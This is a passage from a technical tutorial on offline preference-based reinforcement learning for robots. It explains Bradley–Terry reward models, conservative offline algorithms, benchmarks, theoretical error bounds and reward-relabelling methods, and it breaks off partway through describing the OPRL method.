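# Combining large unlabelled trajectory datasets with a handful of human preference labels

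## Many recorded trajectories and few human comparisons

Offline preference-based reinforcement learning trains a controller, usually for a robot, from a large, unscored log of past behaviour and a small set of human judgements about which of two short clips shows the better behaviour. The learner cannot try anything out during training. Logs are easy to keep, but judgements take people's time, so much of the research is about how far a large log can make up for a shortage of judgements.

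A robotics laboratory may have thousands of logged attempts at a task and a person with time for only ten comparisons. The tutorial *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes a grasping system that learned from about 500,000 logged attempts. Luu, Kim and colleagues (2026) used a much smaller log in *Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They steered a real Sawyer robot arm from a keyboard through 50 attempts at each of two tasks, lifting a banana and opening a drawer, and half of the attempts succeeded. A person then compared pairs of video clips, five pairs for the banana and ten for the drawer. A controller that imitated the log lifted the banana in 2 out of 10 trials and opened the drawer in 4 out of 10. A controller trained on a reward inferred from the comparisons succeeded in 5 out of 10 trials on each task. Ten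 trials per task is thin evidence, but the gap suggests how much a minute of human attention might help.

### The terms and the two datasets

At each time step $t$, the robot is in a *state* $s_t$ (for example, joint angles and object positions, or a camera image) and takes an *action* $a_t$, such as a set of motor commands. The environment then moves to a new state $s_{t+1}$. The triple $(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$ is a *transition*, and a recorded sequence of transitions is a *trajectory*. Humans compare *segments*, which are short stretches of a trajectory. A *policy* $\pi$ is a rule for choosing an action in every state.

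A reward $r(s,a)$ is a number that scores a single step. The *return* adds up the rewards along a trajectory and shrinks the later ones by a *discount factor* $\gamma$ between 0 and 1:

$$G = r(s_0,a_0) + \gamma\, r(s_1,a_1) + \gamma^2 r(s_2,a_2) + \dots$$

The goal of reinforcement learning is to find the policy with the highest expected return. With a discount factor of $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward a hundred steps away is multiplied by about 0.37 when computing the return.

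*From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (Yang, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) sets out the standard form of the problem, in which the learner has two datasets. The first, $\mathcal{D}$, contains reward-free trajectories from one or more earlier policies, which may have been good, mediocre or random. The second, $\mathcal{D}_{\text{pref}}$, contains triples $(\sigma^1, \sigma^2, y)$, where $\sigma^1$ and $\sigma^2$ are segments cut from $\mathcal{D}$ and $y$ is a *preference label*, which is 1 if the human prefers $\sigma^1$, 0 if the human prefers $\sigma^2$, and ½ for a tie. According to *Beyond Reward* (Kang, Shi and colleagues, 2023), the trajectories provide information about how the environment responds to actions, and the preferences about what the task is.

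### From comparisons to a reward

The usual way of turning comparisons into a reward goes back to Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. Earlier researchers had asked people to rank whole trajectories in fairly small problems. Christiano and colleagues showed people clips one to two seconds long and fitted a neural network, the *reward model* $\hat r$, to the answers. They used the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952 that works much like the Elo ratings of chess players. Write $R_1$ and $R_2$ for the rewards that $\hat r$ assigns to the two segments, summed over their steps. The model then puts the probability that the human prefers the first at

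$$P(\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2) = \frac{e^{R_1}}{e^{R_1}+e^{R_2}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(R_1-R_2)}}.$$

If the summed rewards are 3 and 1, the difference is 2 and the probability is $1/(1+e^{-2}) \approx 0.88$. Equal sums give 0.5.

Fitting the reward model means adjusting $\hat r$ to make the recorded answers as probable as possible, which is the same as minimising the cross-entropy loss

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{(\sigma^1,\sigma^2,y)} \big[\, y \log P(\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2) + (1-y)\log P(\sigma^2 \succ \sigma^1)\,\big].$$

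In the example, the loss increases by only $-\ln 0.88 \approx 0.13$ if the human picks the first segment, but by about 2.13 if they pick the second, in which case training will pull the two sums together or reverse their order. People also make mistakes at some constant rate, however obvious the choice, so Christiano and colleagues assumed that one answer in ten is random. That assumption lowers the 0.88 to 0.84 and keeps a single careless answer from dominating the fit.

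The formula depends only on the difference $R_1 - R_2$. If both segments have $k$ steps, adding a constant $c$ to the reward of every step raises both sums by $kc$ and leaves the difference unchanged. For two 50-step segments with sums 3 and 1, adding 10 per step gives 503 and 501, and the probability is still 0.88. So comparisons between segments of equal length cannot determine the zero point of the reward, and no number of them can show whether an ordinary step is worth +10 or −10.

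The reward's zero point is harmless if every episode lasts equally long, because shifting it adds the same amount to every policy's return. It matters once behaviour affects episode length. Adding 10 per step rewards a walking robot for staying upright as long as possible, whatever else it does, while subtracting 10 per step rewards it for falling over at once and ending the episode. Some benchmark tasks include such a constant by design. The true reward for the simulated walking robots in *Preference Transformer* (2023) is forward velocity, minus a penalty for effort, plus a survival bonus. Comparing two clips of equal length in which the robot stays upright throughout can't reveal that bonus, because it adds the same amount to both.

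Christiano and colleagues rescaled the learned rewards to have a mean of zero, because their zero point was otherwise undetermined. They had also found that early endings reveal information about the task even to an agent that never sees a reward, so they replaced these endings with a penalty that the agent had to learn about like any other part of the reward.

### Learning a policy from a fixed log

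Suppose for now that every transition in the log does have a reward. Offline reinforcement learning must find a good policy from that log alone. Most methods estimate a function $Q(s,a)$, the return to expect after taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting well from then on. The textbook procedure runs like this:

1. Take a recorded transition from $s$ to $s'$ under action $a$, with reward $r$.
2. Look up the highest value that the current $Q$ gives to any action in $s'$.
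3. Move $Q(s,a)$ towards the target $r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')$.
4. Repeat over the whole log many times, and let the policy take the action with the highest $Q$.

The error arises in step 2. Suppose the log contains two actions in state $s'$, truly worth 5 and 6, and the network has learned those values well. Eight other actions, each truly worth 4, are not in the log, so the network was never trained on them and its estimates for them range from 1 to 7. The maximum is therefore 7, for an action that nobody has tried. The estimates that are too low do no damage, because they don't affect the maximum. Step 3 then uses the inflated 7 to update the value of the previous state, and the next pass carries the error one state further back.

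A robot that could act would soon try the action, find that it was worth 4, and correct the estimate. In offline training it can't try the action, so the estimate stays wrong. The tutorial *Offline Reinforcement Learning* reports that, in practice, the policy's real return first climbs and then drops sharply as training continues. A larger dataset does not generally fix this, although the pattern looks like overfitting. The errors come from evaluating actions that are unfamiliar from the data, and more recordings of the same behaviour don't add examples of those actions.

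Two remedies are common in work with preferences. One, implicit Q-learning (IQL), never uses the value of an unrecorded action (Kostrikov, Nair and Levine, 2021, *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning*). The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) divides IQL into three parts. First, a state value $V(s)$ summarises how good the better recorded actions in a state are. Second, $Q(s,a)$ is fitted to $r + \gamma V(s')$, without taking a maximum over actions. Third, the policy imitates the recorded actions, weighting each by $e^{\beta(Q(s,a)-V(s))}$ so that it copies good actions much more than poor ones.

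The summary $V(s)$ is an *expectile*, a lopsided average found by minimising squared error with weight $\tau$ on actions that turn out better than the estimate and $1-\tau$ on those that turn out worse. If half of the recorded actions in a state are worth 0 and half are worth 10, then $\tau = 0.5$ gives the ordinary mean, 5, while $\tau = 0.9$ gives 9. As $\tau$ approaches 1, the expectile approaches the best value in the data without exceeding it. Kostrikov and colleagues keep $V$ separate from $Q$ because applying the expectile directly to the targets would also give an action too much credit for a lucky outcome, even one that occurs only one time in twenty.

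Conservative Q-learning (CQL), from Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, does let the algorithm query unrecorded actions, and marks them down. To the usual squared error it adds the term

$$\alpha\Big(\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\mathcal{D},\,a\sim\pi}[Q(s,a)] - \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\mathcal{D}}[Q(s,a)]\Big),$$

which lowers the values of actions that the current policy favours and raises the values of actions in the log. Where the policy and the log agree, the two halves cancel. Where the policy has drifted towards something unrecorded, its value sinks. Kumar and colleagues prove that, for a large enough $\alpha$, the value that the learned $Q$ assigns to the policy is, with high probability, no higher than its true value. The guarantee concerns the policy's average in each state, so single actions that are common in the log may still come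 out too high. Deliberately lowering estimates that the data supports poorly goes by the name of *pessimism*.

Both methods depend on *coverage*, meaning whether the log includes the states and actions that a good policy would visit. They can combine pieces of mediocre trajectories into something better than any single one, but they will not reliably find an action that no trajectory contains. Both also take the rewards in the log as given, so if those rewards are wrong, IQL will imitate the wrong actions.

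### Fit, relabel, train

Christiano and colleagues had people compare clips of their agent's recent behavior throughout training, rather than clips from a fixed log. When they collected comparisons only at the start of training, results were poor. In the video game Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, which led to endless volleys. The team concluded that people generally need to give feedback while the agent is learning.

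The offline setting gives that up. Kang and colleagues credit Shin and Brown, in 2021, with the first attempt at it, which joined the existing method of reward learning to an off-the-shelf offline algorithm. A fixed log takes away part of the difficulty that showed up in Pong, where the agent had moved on to situations that the early clips did not cover: offline training never leaves the logged states. But ten comparisons leave nearly all of those states unjudged too. The procedure that has become standard has two stages, with a clerical step between them:

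1. Fit a reward model to the preference labels with the Bradley–Terry loss.
2. *Relabel* the log: run the reward model over every transition in $\mathcal{D}$ and write in the reward it gives.
3. Train a policy on the relabelled log with an offline algorithm, most often IQL.

The simplest version uses only the human labels in step 1. It is called the *labels-only baseline*, and newer methods try to beat it. Despite the name, the policy still trains on the whole log, and only the reward model is limited to the few labelled pairs. This baseline produced the controller that scored 5 out of 10 on the Sawyer arm. It is weakest in step 2, where a function fitted to a few dozen seconds of video is used to score everything else, and a policy can then exploit the function's mistakes (*reward overoptimisation*).

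"Unlabelled data" means one of three things, depending on the paper, and results about one kind do not carry over to another. The first is transitions without rewards, which make up the log. Every method here uses them, and they provide information about how the environment behaves. The second is pairs of segments that nobody has compared. These are easy to produce, since a log of a million steps, cut into 50-step segments, yields 20,000 segments and about 200 million possible pairs. Luu and colleagues drew 2,000 unlabelled pairs for the banana task and 3,000 for the drawer task from 50 attempts at each. The extra pairs add no new behaviour to the log, so they can improve only the reward model. The third is data from other tasks, such as recordings of an arm closing drawers or a robot exploring without a goal. Such data can widen coverage, but much of it may be useless or harmful for the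 task in hand, and somebody has to decide what reward to give it.

### Label budgets, benchmarks and scripted teachers

What counts as "a handful" of labels varies widely between papers. Christiano and colleagues used 700 human comparisons for simulated robots and 5,500 for Atari games. Yang and colleagues treat 2,000 pairs as the standard budget. Luu and colleagues used only 5 or 10, and they report that most earlier offline work used up to 500 labels on D4RL and up to 10,000 on Meta-World, two popular benchmarks. Christiano and colleagues' contractors took three to five seconds per comparison on average. At that pace, ten labels take under a minute, 2,000 take roughly two to three hours, and 10,000 take more than a working day.

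Whether a given number of labels is small depends on the task. When Luu and colleagues varied the number of labels, the labels-only baseline needed roughly 50 to 100 on D4RL and around 1,000 on Meta-World to match a policy trained on the true reward. Good performance with 500 labels on D4RL is therefore weak evidence that a method works when labels are scarce.

D4RL, which Fu, Nachum and colleagues (2020), in *D4RL*, released, is a collection of simulated control tasks, each with a fixed dataset of typically a million steps. Its walking and hopping tasks come in several grades. A "medium" dataset records a half-trained policy, "medium-replay" keeps everything that policy did while it was learning, and "medium-expert" mixes expert and poorer runs in equal parts. Researchers usually report a *normalised score*, which *Peng's Q(λ) for Conservative Value Estimation in Offline Reinforcement Learning*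 (2026) gives as

$$100 \times \frac{\text{average return} - \text{return of a random policy}}{\text{return of an expert policy} - \text{return of a random policy}},$$

so that 0 is random behaviour and 100 is an expert's.

AntMaze, the D4RL task family in which a four-legged robot must cross a maze, is harder. The reward is 1 at the goal and 0 elsewhere, and the score is the percentage of episodes that reach the goal. In the "diverse" datasets the robot heads from random starts to random goals, and in the "play" datasets it heads between hand-picked places that need not include the test goal. A good policy has to stitch together parts of journeys toward other goals. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) points out that a route planner steered all of these journeys, which leaves the coverage narrow, and that the recorded behaviour in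 one of the datasets scores only 1.0.

Meta-World is a set of simulated robot-arm tasks, such as opening a door or sweeping an object into a hole, scored by success rate. Yang and colleagues ran most of their tests outside D4RL because almost any labels produce good results on some benchmarks.

Most of the preference labels in these experiments come from a *scripted teacher*, a program that looks up the true reward of both segments and prefers the one with the higher sum. Yang and colleagues have theirs declare a tie when the two sums are close, and in some runs they flip a share of its answers to imitate human error. Scripted teachers make experiments easy to run and repeat, but their labels don't reliably match the effect of human ones. Christiano and colleagues found that human labels ranged from half as useful as scripted ones to equally useful, depending on the robot task. On one task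 human labels did clearly better, apparently because the labellers had been asked to favour a robot that stood upright. Similarly, Luu and colleagues found that on D4RL's medium-replay dataset for a one-legged hopping robot, scripted labels failed with every method they tried, even in large numbers, so they used human labels instead.

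## What unlabelled trajectories can and cannot reveal

The case for adding a large unlabelled log to a few comparisons rests on three claims:

1. Trajectories show how the world responds to actions, whatever the reward.
2. A learned policy falls short of the best one partly because the learner knows too little about how the world responds, and partly because it has the wrong reward.
3. Reward-free data reduces the error about the world directly. It reduces the error about the reward only if the reward varies regularly with something visible in the data.

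The first two claims are fairly safe. The condition in the last one can fail without leaving any sign in the log.

### How the world responds

Suppose a log contains 100 attempts to pull a drawer by its handle, and the gripper slipped in 20 of them. The estimated slip rate of 20% is equally useful whether someone wants the drawer open or wants the robot to practise its grip and leave the drawer alone. In *Preference Elicitation for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Pace, Schölkopf and colleagues (2024) therefore fit the model of the world and the reward separately. They choose the world model that makes the recorded next states most probable, without using any preferences, and fit the reward to the preference labels alone. Each fit leaves a set of alternatives that explain the data almost as well. They then look for the policy that does best under the worst combination of world model and reward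 from the two sets.

One way to measure a log's coverage is to compare how often the best policy and the log visit the same state and action. If the best policy spends 20% of its steps gripping the handle, and gripping makes up 1% of the log, the ratio is 20. The largest ratio over all states and actions is the *density ratio*. It is infinite if the log omits any state and action that the best policy visits.

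### Splitting the shortfall

Write $V(\pi)$ for a policy's true expected return and $\hat V(\pi)$ for a pessimistic estimate of it, with the reward's zero point fixed by convention. The learner picks the policy $\hat\pi$ with the highest estimate, so $\hat V(\hat\pi)$ is at least as high as $\hat V(\pi^*)$, where $\pi^*$ is the best policy. Because the estimate is pessimistic, $\hat\pi$ is truly worth at least $\hat V(\hat\pi)$. Therefore

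$$V(\pi^*) - V(\hat\pi) \;\le\; V(\pi^*) - \hat V(\pi^*).$$

If the best policy is worth 10 and the learner estimates it at 7, the learner will choose a policy worth at least 7 and lose at most 3. This maximum loss depends only on how much the learner underrates the best policy, however badly it underrates useless ones.

That underrating has two parts. Let $V_{T,R}$ be the best policy's value under the true world $T$ and true reward $R$, and put hats on the learned versions. Adding and subtracting the value under the learned world and the true reward gives

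$$V_{T,R} - V_{\hat T,\hat R} = \big(V_{T,R} - V_{\hat T,R}\big) + \big(V_{\hat T,R} - V_{\hat T,\hat R}\big).$$

The first bracket is zero if the learner's model of the world is exact, and the second is zero if its model of the reward is exact. Pace and colleagues prove a bound with the same two parts. The part due to the world shrinks as one over the square root of the number of recorded transitions, and the part due to the reward as one over the square root of the number of comparisons. The bound holds even if the learner draws its pairs from the log at random. Each part has its own coverage factor, so the comparisons, like the log, must be informative about what the best policy does. They don't aim for a total error below the part due to the world, although they note that the total could be lower. An error in the reward could happen to cancel an error about the world.

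The reward part has a convenient form in Ren and Xie (2026), in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, where $\mu$ is the policy that produced the log and $H$ is the number of steps in an episode:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}\Big[\sum_{h=1}^{H}(r-\hat r)\Big] - \mathbb{E}_{\mu}\Big[\sum_{h=1}^{H}(r-\hat r)\Big].$$

If the learned reward is 10 too high at every step, the two halves cancel, because this is the same harmless shift in the reward's zero point. The harm comes from misjudging the reward for whatever the best policy does differently from the logged trajectories.

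### Two rewards that no log can tell apart

Imagine a robot arm that puts a cup away. Some recordings end with the cup still on the table, some with it upright on a shelf, and some with it upside down on the shelf. Every labelled pair happens to compare the table with the upright cup, and people usually prefer the upright cup. Two reward functions fit:

| Segment ends with the cup | Reward A | Reward B |
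|---|---|---|
| on the table | 0 | 0 |
| upright on the shelf | 1 | 1 |
| upside down on the shelf | 2 | −1 |

Reward A suits an owner who wants to keep dust out, and reward B suits one who wants to pour coffee straight away. Both assign a probability of 0.73 to each answer that favours the upright cup, so the labels can't distinguish between them.

The log can't either. How probable a recording is depends on the world and on the policy that produced it. If that policy had nothing to do with the owner's wishes, the probability of all the data under a reward $R$ is

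$$P(\text{log, labels} \mid R) = P(\text{log}) \times \prod_i P(y_i \mid \sigma_i^1, \sigma_i^2, R).$$

The first factor doesn't contain $R$, and the second is the same for A and B because they agree on every labelled segment. A million more recordings of upside-down cups would multiply both sides of the comparison by the same number.

Under A the robot should turn the cup over, and under B it should leave it upright. If it turns the cup over with probability $p$, it loses $1-p$ points on average when A is true and $2p$ when B is true. The best compromise is $p = 1/3$, which loses two thirds of a point on average in either case. Because the log cannot distinguish A from B, no algorithm can guarantee a smaller loss, however large the log is. A pessimistic learner compares the worst case for each choice, which is 1 for upright and −1 for upside down, and leaves the cup upright. This avoids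 the loss of 2 under B but still loses 1 under A, where the owner was worried about dust.

One more comparison, between an upright cup and an upside-down one, would help distinguish reward A from reward B, which the million recordings could not do. A person with reward A prefers the upside-down cup with probability 0.73, and a person with reward B prefers it with probability 0.12. If the person chooses the upside-down cup, the odds in favour of A increase about sixfold.

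If the person steering the robot was trying to do the task, the log does depend on the reward, and frequent behaviour is probably good behaviour. The keyboard-driven Sawyer recordings contain this kind of hint about the reward, but logs from random or half-trained policies contain little or no such information.

### Assumptions that break the tie

Methods that learn about the reward from unlabelled data must add an assumption about how rewards behave outside the labelled segments.

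A common assumption is that similar behaviour has similar reward: $|R(\sigma) - R(\sigma')| \le L\, d(\sigma,\sigma')$, where $d$ is a distance between segments and $L$ limits how fast the reward can change with distance. Unlabelled data helps because it shows which segments lie close together or form groups. An upside-down cup differs from an upright one by a turn of the wrist, so a distance based on joint angles might put them 0.2 apart. If $L = 1$ and the upright cup is worth 1, the upside-down cup must be worth between 0.8 and 1.2. This rules out both A and B, even though one of them is true. The assumption works well when the distance reflects what people care about, but does harm when a small visible difference matters a great deal.

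The learner could instead assume that the reward is a weighted sum of a few features, which it may have found by pretraining on the log. With one feature for "on the shelf" and another for "upside down", the existing labels fix the first weight at 1 but leave the second undetermined, since A sets it to +1 and B to −2. The labels still can't separate A from B, but only one number is now unknown, and comparisons that vary the "upside down" feature would determine it for every recording in the log. However, if pretraining finds a feature for the position of the elbow and none for the orientation of the cup, the learner can't represent the right reward.

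The crudest assumption is that unlabelled behaviour is mostly poor, so giving it a low reward will usually be right. Under this assumption, the robot leaves the cup upright, which is correct under B and wrong under A. Whether the assumption is reasonable depends on the log. In the banana-lifting data for the Sawyer arm, 25 of 50 attempts succeeded, and the five labelled pairs covered at most ten attempts. Marking the rest as failures would have mislabelled at least 15 successes.

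### How each error falls with more data

Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *OPRIDE*, put the two errors into one formula. OPRIDE is a method that chooses which pairs to show a person. Theorem 4 says that the expected shortfall of its theoretical version is at most of the order of

$$\underbrace{\sqrt{\frac{C^{\dagger}\log(N|\mathcal{Q}||\Pi|)}{N(1-\gamma)^2}}}_{\text{offline error}} + \underbrace{\sqrt{\frac{\kappa\, d_{\text{Elu}}(\Delta\mathcal{R},1/K)\,\log(K|\Delta\mathcal{R}|)}{K(1-\gamma)}}}_{\text{preference error}}.$$

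$N$ is the size of the log, $K$ the number of comparisons and $\gamma$ the discount factor. The sets $\mathcal{Q}$ and $\Pi$ contain the value functions and policies that the learner considers. $\Delta\mathcal{R}$ contains the candidate functions for the difference in return between two trajectories, because comparisons give information only about that difference. The theorem assumes that $\mathcal{Q}$ and $\Pi$ contain the correct value functions and policies, and that updating any function in $\mathcal{Q}$ gives another function in $\mathcal{Q}$.

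The *coverage coefficient* $C^{\dagger}$ measures how well a check on the log carries over to the best policy. A value function should satisfy $Q(s,a) = r + \gamma Q(s',a')$ on average, and its Bellman error is the amount by which it misses. $C^{\dagger}$ is the largest ratio, over all candidate value functions, of the squared Bellman error on the states and actions the best policy visits to the squared Bellman error on those in the log. It never exceeds the density ratio. Since the formula contains $C^{\dagger}/N$, a coefficient of 20 requires about 20 times as much data as a coefficient of 1.

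The *Eluder dimension* $d_{\text{Elu}}$ of a class of functions measures how many trajectory pairs in a row can each give the learner new information. It is the length of the longest sequence of pairs in which, for each new pair, two functions in the class nearly agree on all the earlier pairs but differ noticeably on this one. If the return is a weighted sum of $d$ known features, the dimension is roughly $d$, because about $d$ well-chosen comparisons determine the rest. If every trajectory can have any return, the dimension grows with the number of trajectories.

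The *link non-linearity* $\kappa$ is $1/\sigma'(2R_{\max})$, where $\sigma$ is the S-shaped Bradley–Terry curve, $\sigma'$ is its slope and $R_{\max}$ is the largest possible return. When one trajectory is far better than the other, people nearly always give the same answer, so it is hard to tell from their answers *how much* better it is. The value of $\kappa$ rises from about 9.5 when $R_{\max} = 1$ to about 405 when $R_{\max} = 3$.

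Ignoring logarithmic factors, going from 10 comparisons to 1,000 divides the preference error by $\sqrt{100} = 10$, while increasing $N$ does not change it. Suppose the offline error is 0.1 and the preference error is 0.5, for a total of 0.6. Using 100 times as many comparisons reduces the total to 0.15, while using 100 times as many trajectories reduces it only to 0.51. Even with unlimited trajectories, the total would not fall below 0.5.

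This upper bound applies to an algorithm that chooses its own queries, so it gives no guarantee for ten pairs that somebody happened to label. The version of the algorithm in Theorem 4 also runs exploratory policies and shows people the resulting new trajectories, which a purely offline learner can't do. For queries taken from the log, Yang and colleagues add a third term to the bound. This term falls as $1/\sqrt{N}$, so a larger log also helps by offering better pairs to compare. The upper bound doesn't rule out that more unlabelled data could reduce the error about the reward, but the cup example proves that no algorithm can guarantee such a reduction.

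The preference error doesn't depend on $N$ because the theorem fixes the set of candidate rewards without using the log. A method that uses the log to narrow that set can reduce $d_{\text{Elu}}$, and reducing it from 100 to 4 would divide the preference error by five, as much as collecting 25 times as many comparisons. Narrowing the set is the most promising way to use unlabelled data to help learn the reward, but the theorem doesn't cover it. Even the theorem's linear special case assumes the features are known, so it leaves out the error from learning the wrong ones.

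### One judgement for a whole trajectory

Ren and Xie study what a learner loses when it sees a single judgement for a whole trajectory and no reward for each step. Episodes have $H$ steps, with rewards between 0 and 1. In one version, each of $n$ trajectories comes with a noisy score whose average is the total reward. In the other, the learner sees $n$ pairs of complete trajectories and a Bradley–Terry preference for each pair. The learner has no separate unlabelled log, so it also learns about the environment from the labelled trajectories.

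Their algorithm, OPAC, doesn't fit a reward first and relabel afterwards. It repeats two steps:

1. For the current policy, choose a reward and a value function *together*. They should fit the labels, agree with each other along the recorded transitions, and make the policy's actions look as poor as possible compared with the recorded ones.
2. Shift the policy towards actions that still have a high value.

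At the end, the algorithm randomly picks one of the policies from its rounds and follows it for the whole episode. To use preferences instead of scores, Ren and Xie change only how the algorithm fits the labels, replacing squared error with the Bradley–Terry loss.

For scores, the shortfall is at most on the order of $H^2\sqrt{C_{sa}/n}$, ignoring logarithms and assuming that the candidate sets contain the required elements. For preferences, the bound is this term times a constant that depends on how informative the comparisons are, plus a smaller term on the order of $\sqrt{HC_{sa}/n}$ with its own constant.

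$C_{sa}$ is the density ratio, taken separately at each step of the episode. It is small if, at every step, the log contains each state and action that the best policy would visit at that step, and not too rarely. No single trajectory has to be good from start to finish. Suppose a task consists of 20 choices between two actions, and the logged actions were chosen at random. Each correct choice appears half the time, so $C_{sa}$ is 2, but all 20 appear together only about once in a million trajectories. According to Ren and Xie, earlier analyses of preferences often needed coverage of whole trajectories. Their analysis is therefore an improvement for logs of mediocre attempts, though it still gives no guarantee if the log lacks one essential action.

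For learning from scores, Ren and Xie construct tasks in which every algorithm loses at least a constant times $H^2/\sqrt{n}$, so OPAC's dependence on $H$ and $n$ is the best possible. They state no matching lower bound for preferences. Their hard task has two actions and a $C_{sa}$ of at most 2. It has only one state per step, so the next state is always certain, and more trajectories without scores would teach the learner nothing new about the environment. The difficulty comes entirely from combining $H$ rewards into one score. This raises the number of trajectories needed by a factor of $H$ over the known lower bound for learners that see every step's reward.

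All of this depends on the return being a *sum* of rewards. Ren and Xie also consider tasks in which a trajectory succeeds only if every step succeeds, and the learner sees only success or failure. Any learner may then need on the order of $2^H$ trajectories, again with a $C_{sa}$ of at most 2, because nearly every trajectory contains a mistake somewhere and all of these failures get the same label. For 20 steps, that means hundreds of thousands of labelled trajectories or more. The Bradley–Terry model of summed rewards rests on the assumption that tasks are not like this, which may be optimistic for an assembly task where one dropped screw spoils the result.

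### Ten labels and a neural network

At the scale of the Sawyer experiments, none of these bounds is numerically useful. For an episode of 50 steps, a $C_{sa}$ of 2 and ten comparisons, the leading term in Ren and Xie's bound is about 1,100, ignoring constants, but the shortfall cannot exceed 50. By the same rough arithmetic, guaranteeing a shortfall of at most 5 would take about 500,000 trajectories labelled with scores. Theorem 4 is no more useful, because with a discount factor of 0.99 and rewards of up to 1, returns can reach 100 and $\kappa$ has 87 digits. Yang and colleagues say that the theorem agrees with their finding that about ten queries usually give reasonable performance. It agrees on the direction, since a large log leaves less to learn from the comparisons, but the figure of ten comes from the experiments.

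A large neural network is also a poor match for the sets of candidates in these theorems. It can fit ten answers in many ways and still give either answer to the eleventh, so its Eluder dimension is far larger than ten. The proofs cover every candidate that fits, and Pace and colleagues assume that the learner can identify the models and their uncertainty without any optimisation error. In practice, gradient descent stops at one of the many reward functions that fit, and which one depends on the architecture, the inputs, the length of training and the random starting weights. These choices break ties too, as unstated assumptions about the reward. Two networks that differ only in their starting weights can agree on all ten labels but disagree about much of the log.

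## Labelling the whole dataset with a learned reward model

Many reward functions fit the preference labels, and relabelling commits the learner to one of them. If the reward model is accurate, people can reuse old recordings for a task that nobody had in mind when making them. Any mistakes it makes become part of the dataset, and the offline algorithm that runs next cannot distinguish them from correct rewards.

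### Reward sketching

Roboticists relabelled large logs before anyone did so with offline preferences. In *Scaling data-driven robotics with reward sketching and batch reinforcement learning* (2019), Cabi, Gómez Colmenarejo and colleagues kept over 400 hours of recordings of a Sawyer arm. The recordings came from people steering the arm, trained policies, and a script that moved the gripper to random places and opened and closed it at random times. To define a new task, such as stacking a green block on a red one, an annotator played back an episode and drew a curve from 0 to 1 showing how close the robot was to finishing. One person could annotate hundreds of frames a minute.

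Annotators agreed about which moments of an episode were better, but not about the scale of the curve. Cabi and colleagues therefore trained the reward network $r$ largely on order. If the sketch puts frame $x_q$ more than 0.2 above frame $x_t$ from the same episode, the network pays the penalty

$$\max\{0,\; r(x_t) - r(x_q) + 0.1\},$$

which is zero once $x_q$ has a reward at least 0.1 higher. A second penalty, with ten times the weight, pushes frames that the annotator marked as successful above 0.9 and all other frames below 0.7.

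For the stacking task, people sketched rewards for 1,201 of 37,900 episodes, and the network supplied rewards for the rest. A policy trained on this data stacked ordinary blocks in 60% of trials. A separate policy for lifting a green block, whose reward network learned from 894 sketched episodes, succeeded in 80% of trials. Both tests used ten starting positions. A third policy, for lifting a cloth, succeeded in 74% of 50 trials.

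The most informative test kept the reward network fixed and changed only the recordings that the policy learned from. The policy never lifted the block when trained on the lifting episodes alone, and it succeeded in at most 10% of trials when trained on the stacking episodes alone. Removing only the random script's recordings cut lifting success on unfamiliar objects from 50% to 20%. Much of the policy's success therefore depended on relabelled recordings of other behaviour. However, the task-specific sets were also several times smaller, so the test doesn't separate the effect of variety from that of quantity.

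### Assuming that unlabelled steps earn nothing

Konyushkova, Żołna and colleagues (2020), in *Semi-supervised reward learning for offline reinforcement learning*, looked for ways to use fewer annotations. They used a simulated robot arm that learned from camera images, with about 8,000 recorded episodes for each of four tasks, half of them available for learning the reward. The true reward is 1 at steps where the task is solved and 0 elsewhere, so the reward model only has to classify each step as solved or not.

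They tried two kinds of annotation. One is a list of successful episodes that doesn't say when the success occurs. The other gives the reward at every step of a few successful episodes. The variants differ in the targets that they give the reward model:

| Variant | Annotation | Target in annotated episodes | Target at unlabelled steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQIL | successful episodes | 1 at every step, used directly as the reward | 0, used directly as the reward |
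| ORIL | successful episodes | 1 at every step | 0, with corrections for wrong targets |
| TGR | successful episodes | 0 up to a fixed time, then 1 | 0 |
| TGR-i | successful episodes | as TGR, then predictions from a model trained on the other half of the data | the same |
| sup-demo | reward at every step | the true reward | none |
| sup-and-flat | reward at every step | the true reward | 0 |

Policies that imitated the successful episodes scored between a third and two thirds as high as a policy trained on the true reward. SQIL did well on one task and worse than imitation on two others. ORIL improved considerably on imitation, and TGR-i was among the best methods on all four tasks. These variants used between 181 and 371 successful episodes per task.

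With step-by-step annotation, 16 to 47 episodes were enough for sup-and-flat to perform almost as well as the policy trained on the true reward. The variant sup-demo used the same annotations but ignored the unlabelled steps, and its results ranged from good to no better than imitation. It seldom matched sup-and-flat, even with eight times as many annotated episodes.

Some of the zeros in sup-and-flat are false, because the unlabelled episodes include successes. But each episode ended 20 steps after the robot solved the task, or after 400 steps if it never did, so false zeros are a small minority. They also tend to dilute the reward without reversing its order. Suppose steps that look like success make up 10% of the annotated steps and 5% of the unlabelled ones. The loss gives both groups equal weight, and it is lowest when the model gives such steps a reward of

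$$\frac{0.10}{0.10+0.05} \approx 0.67.$$

Steps that look like failure get 0, so successful steps still rank higher. This fails if the network memorises the annotated episodes and gives 0 to everything else. To guard against that, TGR-i never uses a model to label the data it was trained on.

The training figures don't include all the episodes that Konyushkova and colleagues annotated. They annotated another 59 to 101 episodes per task to choose between reward models, which is more than sup-and-flat used for training.

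None of these annotations is a preference label, although Cabi and colleagues call their sketches preferences. A sketch of a 200-step episode orders up to 19,900 pairs of frames, while a preference label orders one pair of segments, so sixteen annotated episodes contain far more information than sixteen comparisons. Annotations also mark success and failure on an absolute scale. A reward model fitted to comparisons has an arbitrary zero point, so giving unlabelled steps a reward of 0 is meaningless until someone fixes the scale.

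### The version with preferences

Shin, Dragan and Brown (2023), in *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning*, replaced the annotations with comparisons. The same three researchers had described the approach earlier, in *Offline Preference-Based Apprenticeship Learning* (2021). Their method, OPRL, works as follows:

1. Train seven reward networks on the labels collected so far. They differ only in their random starting weights.
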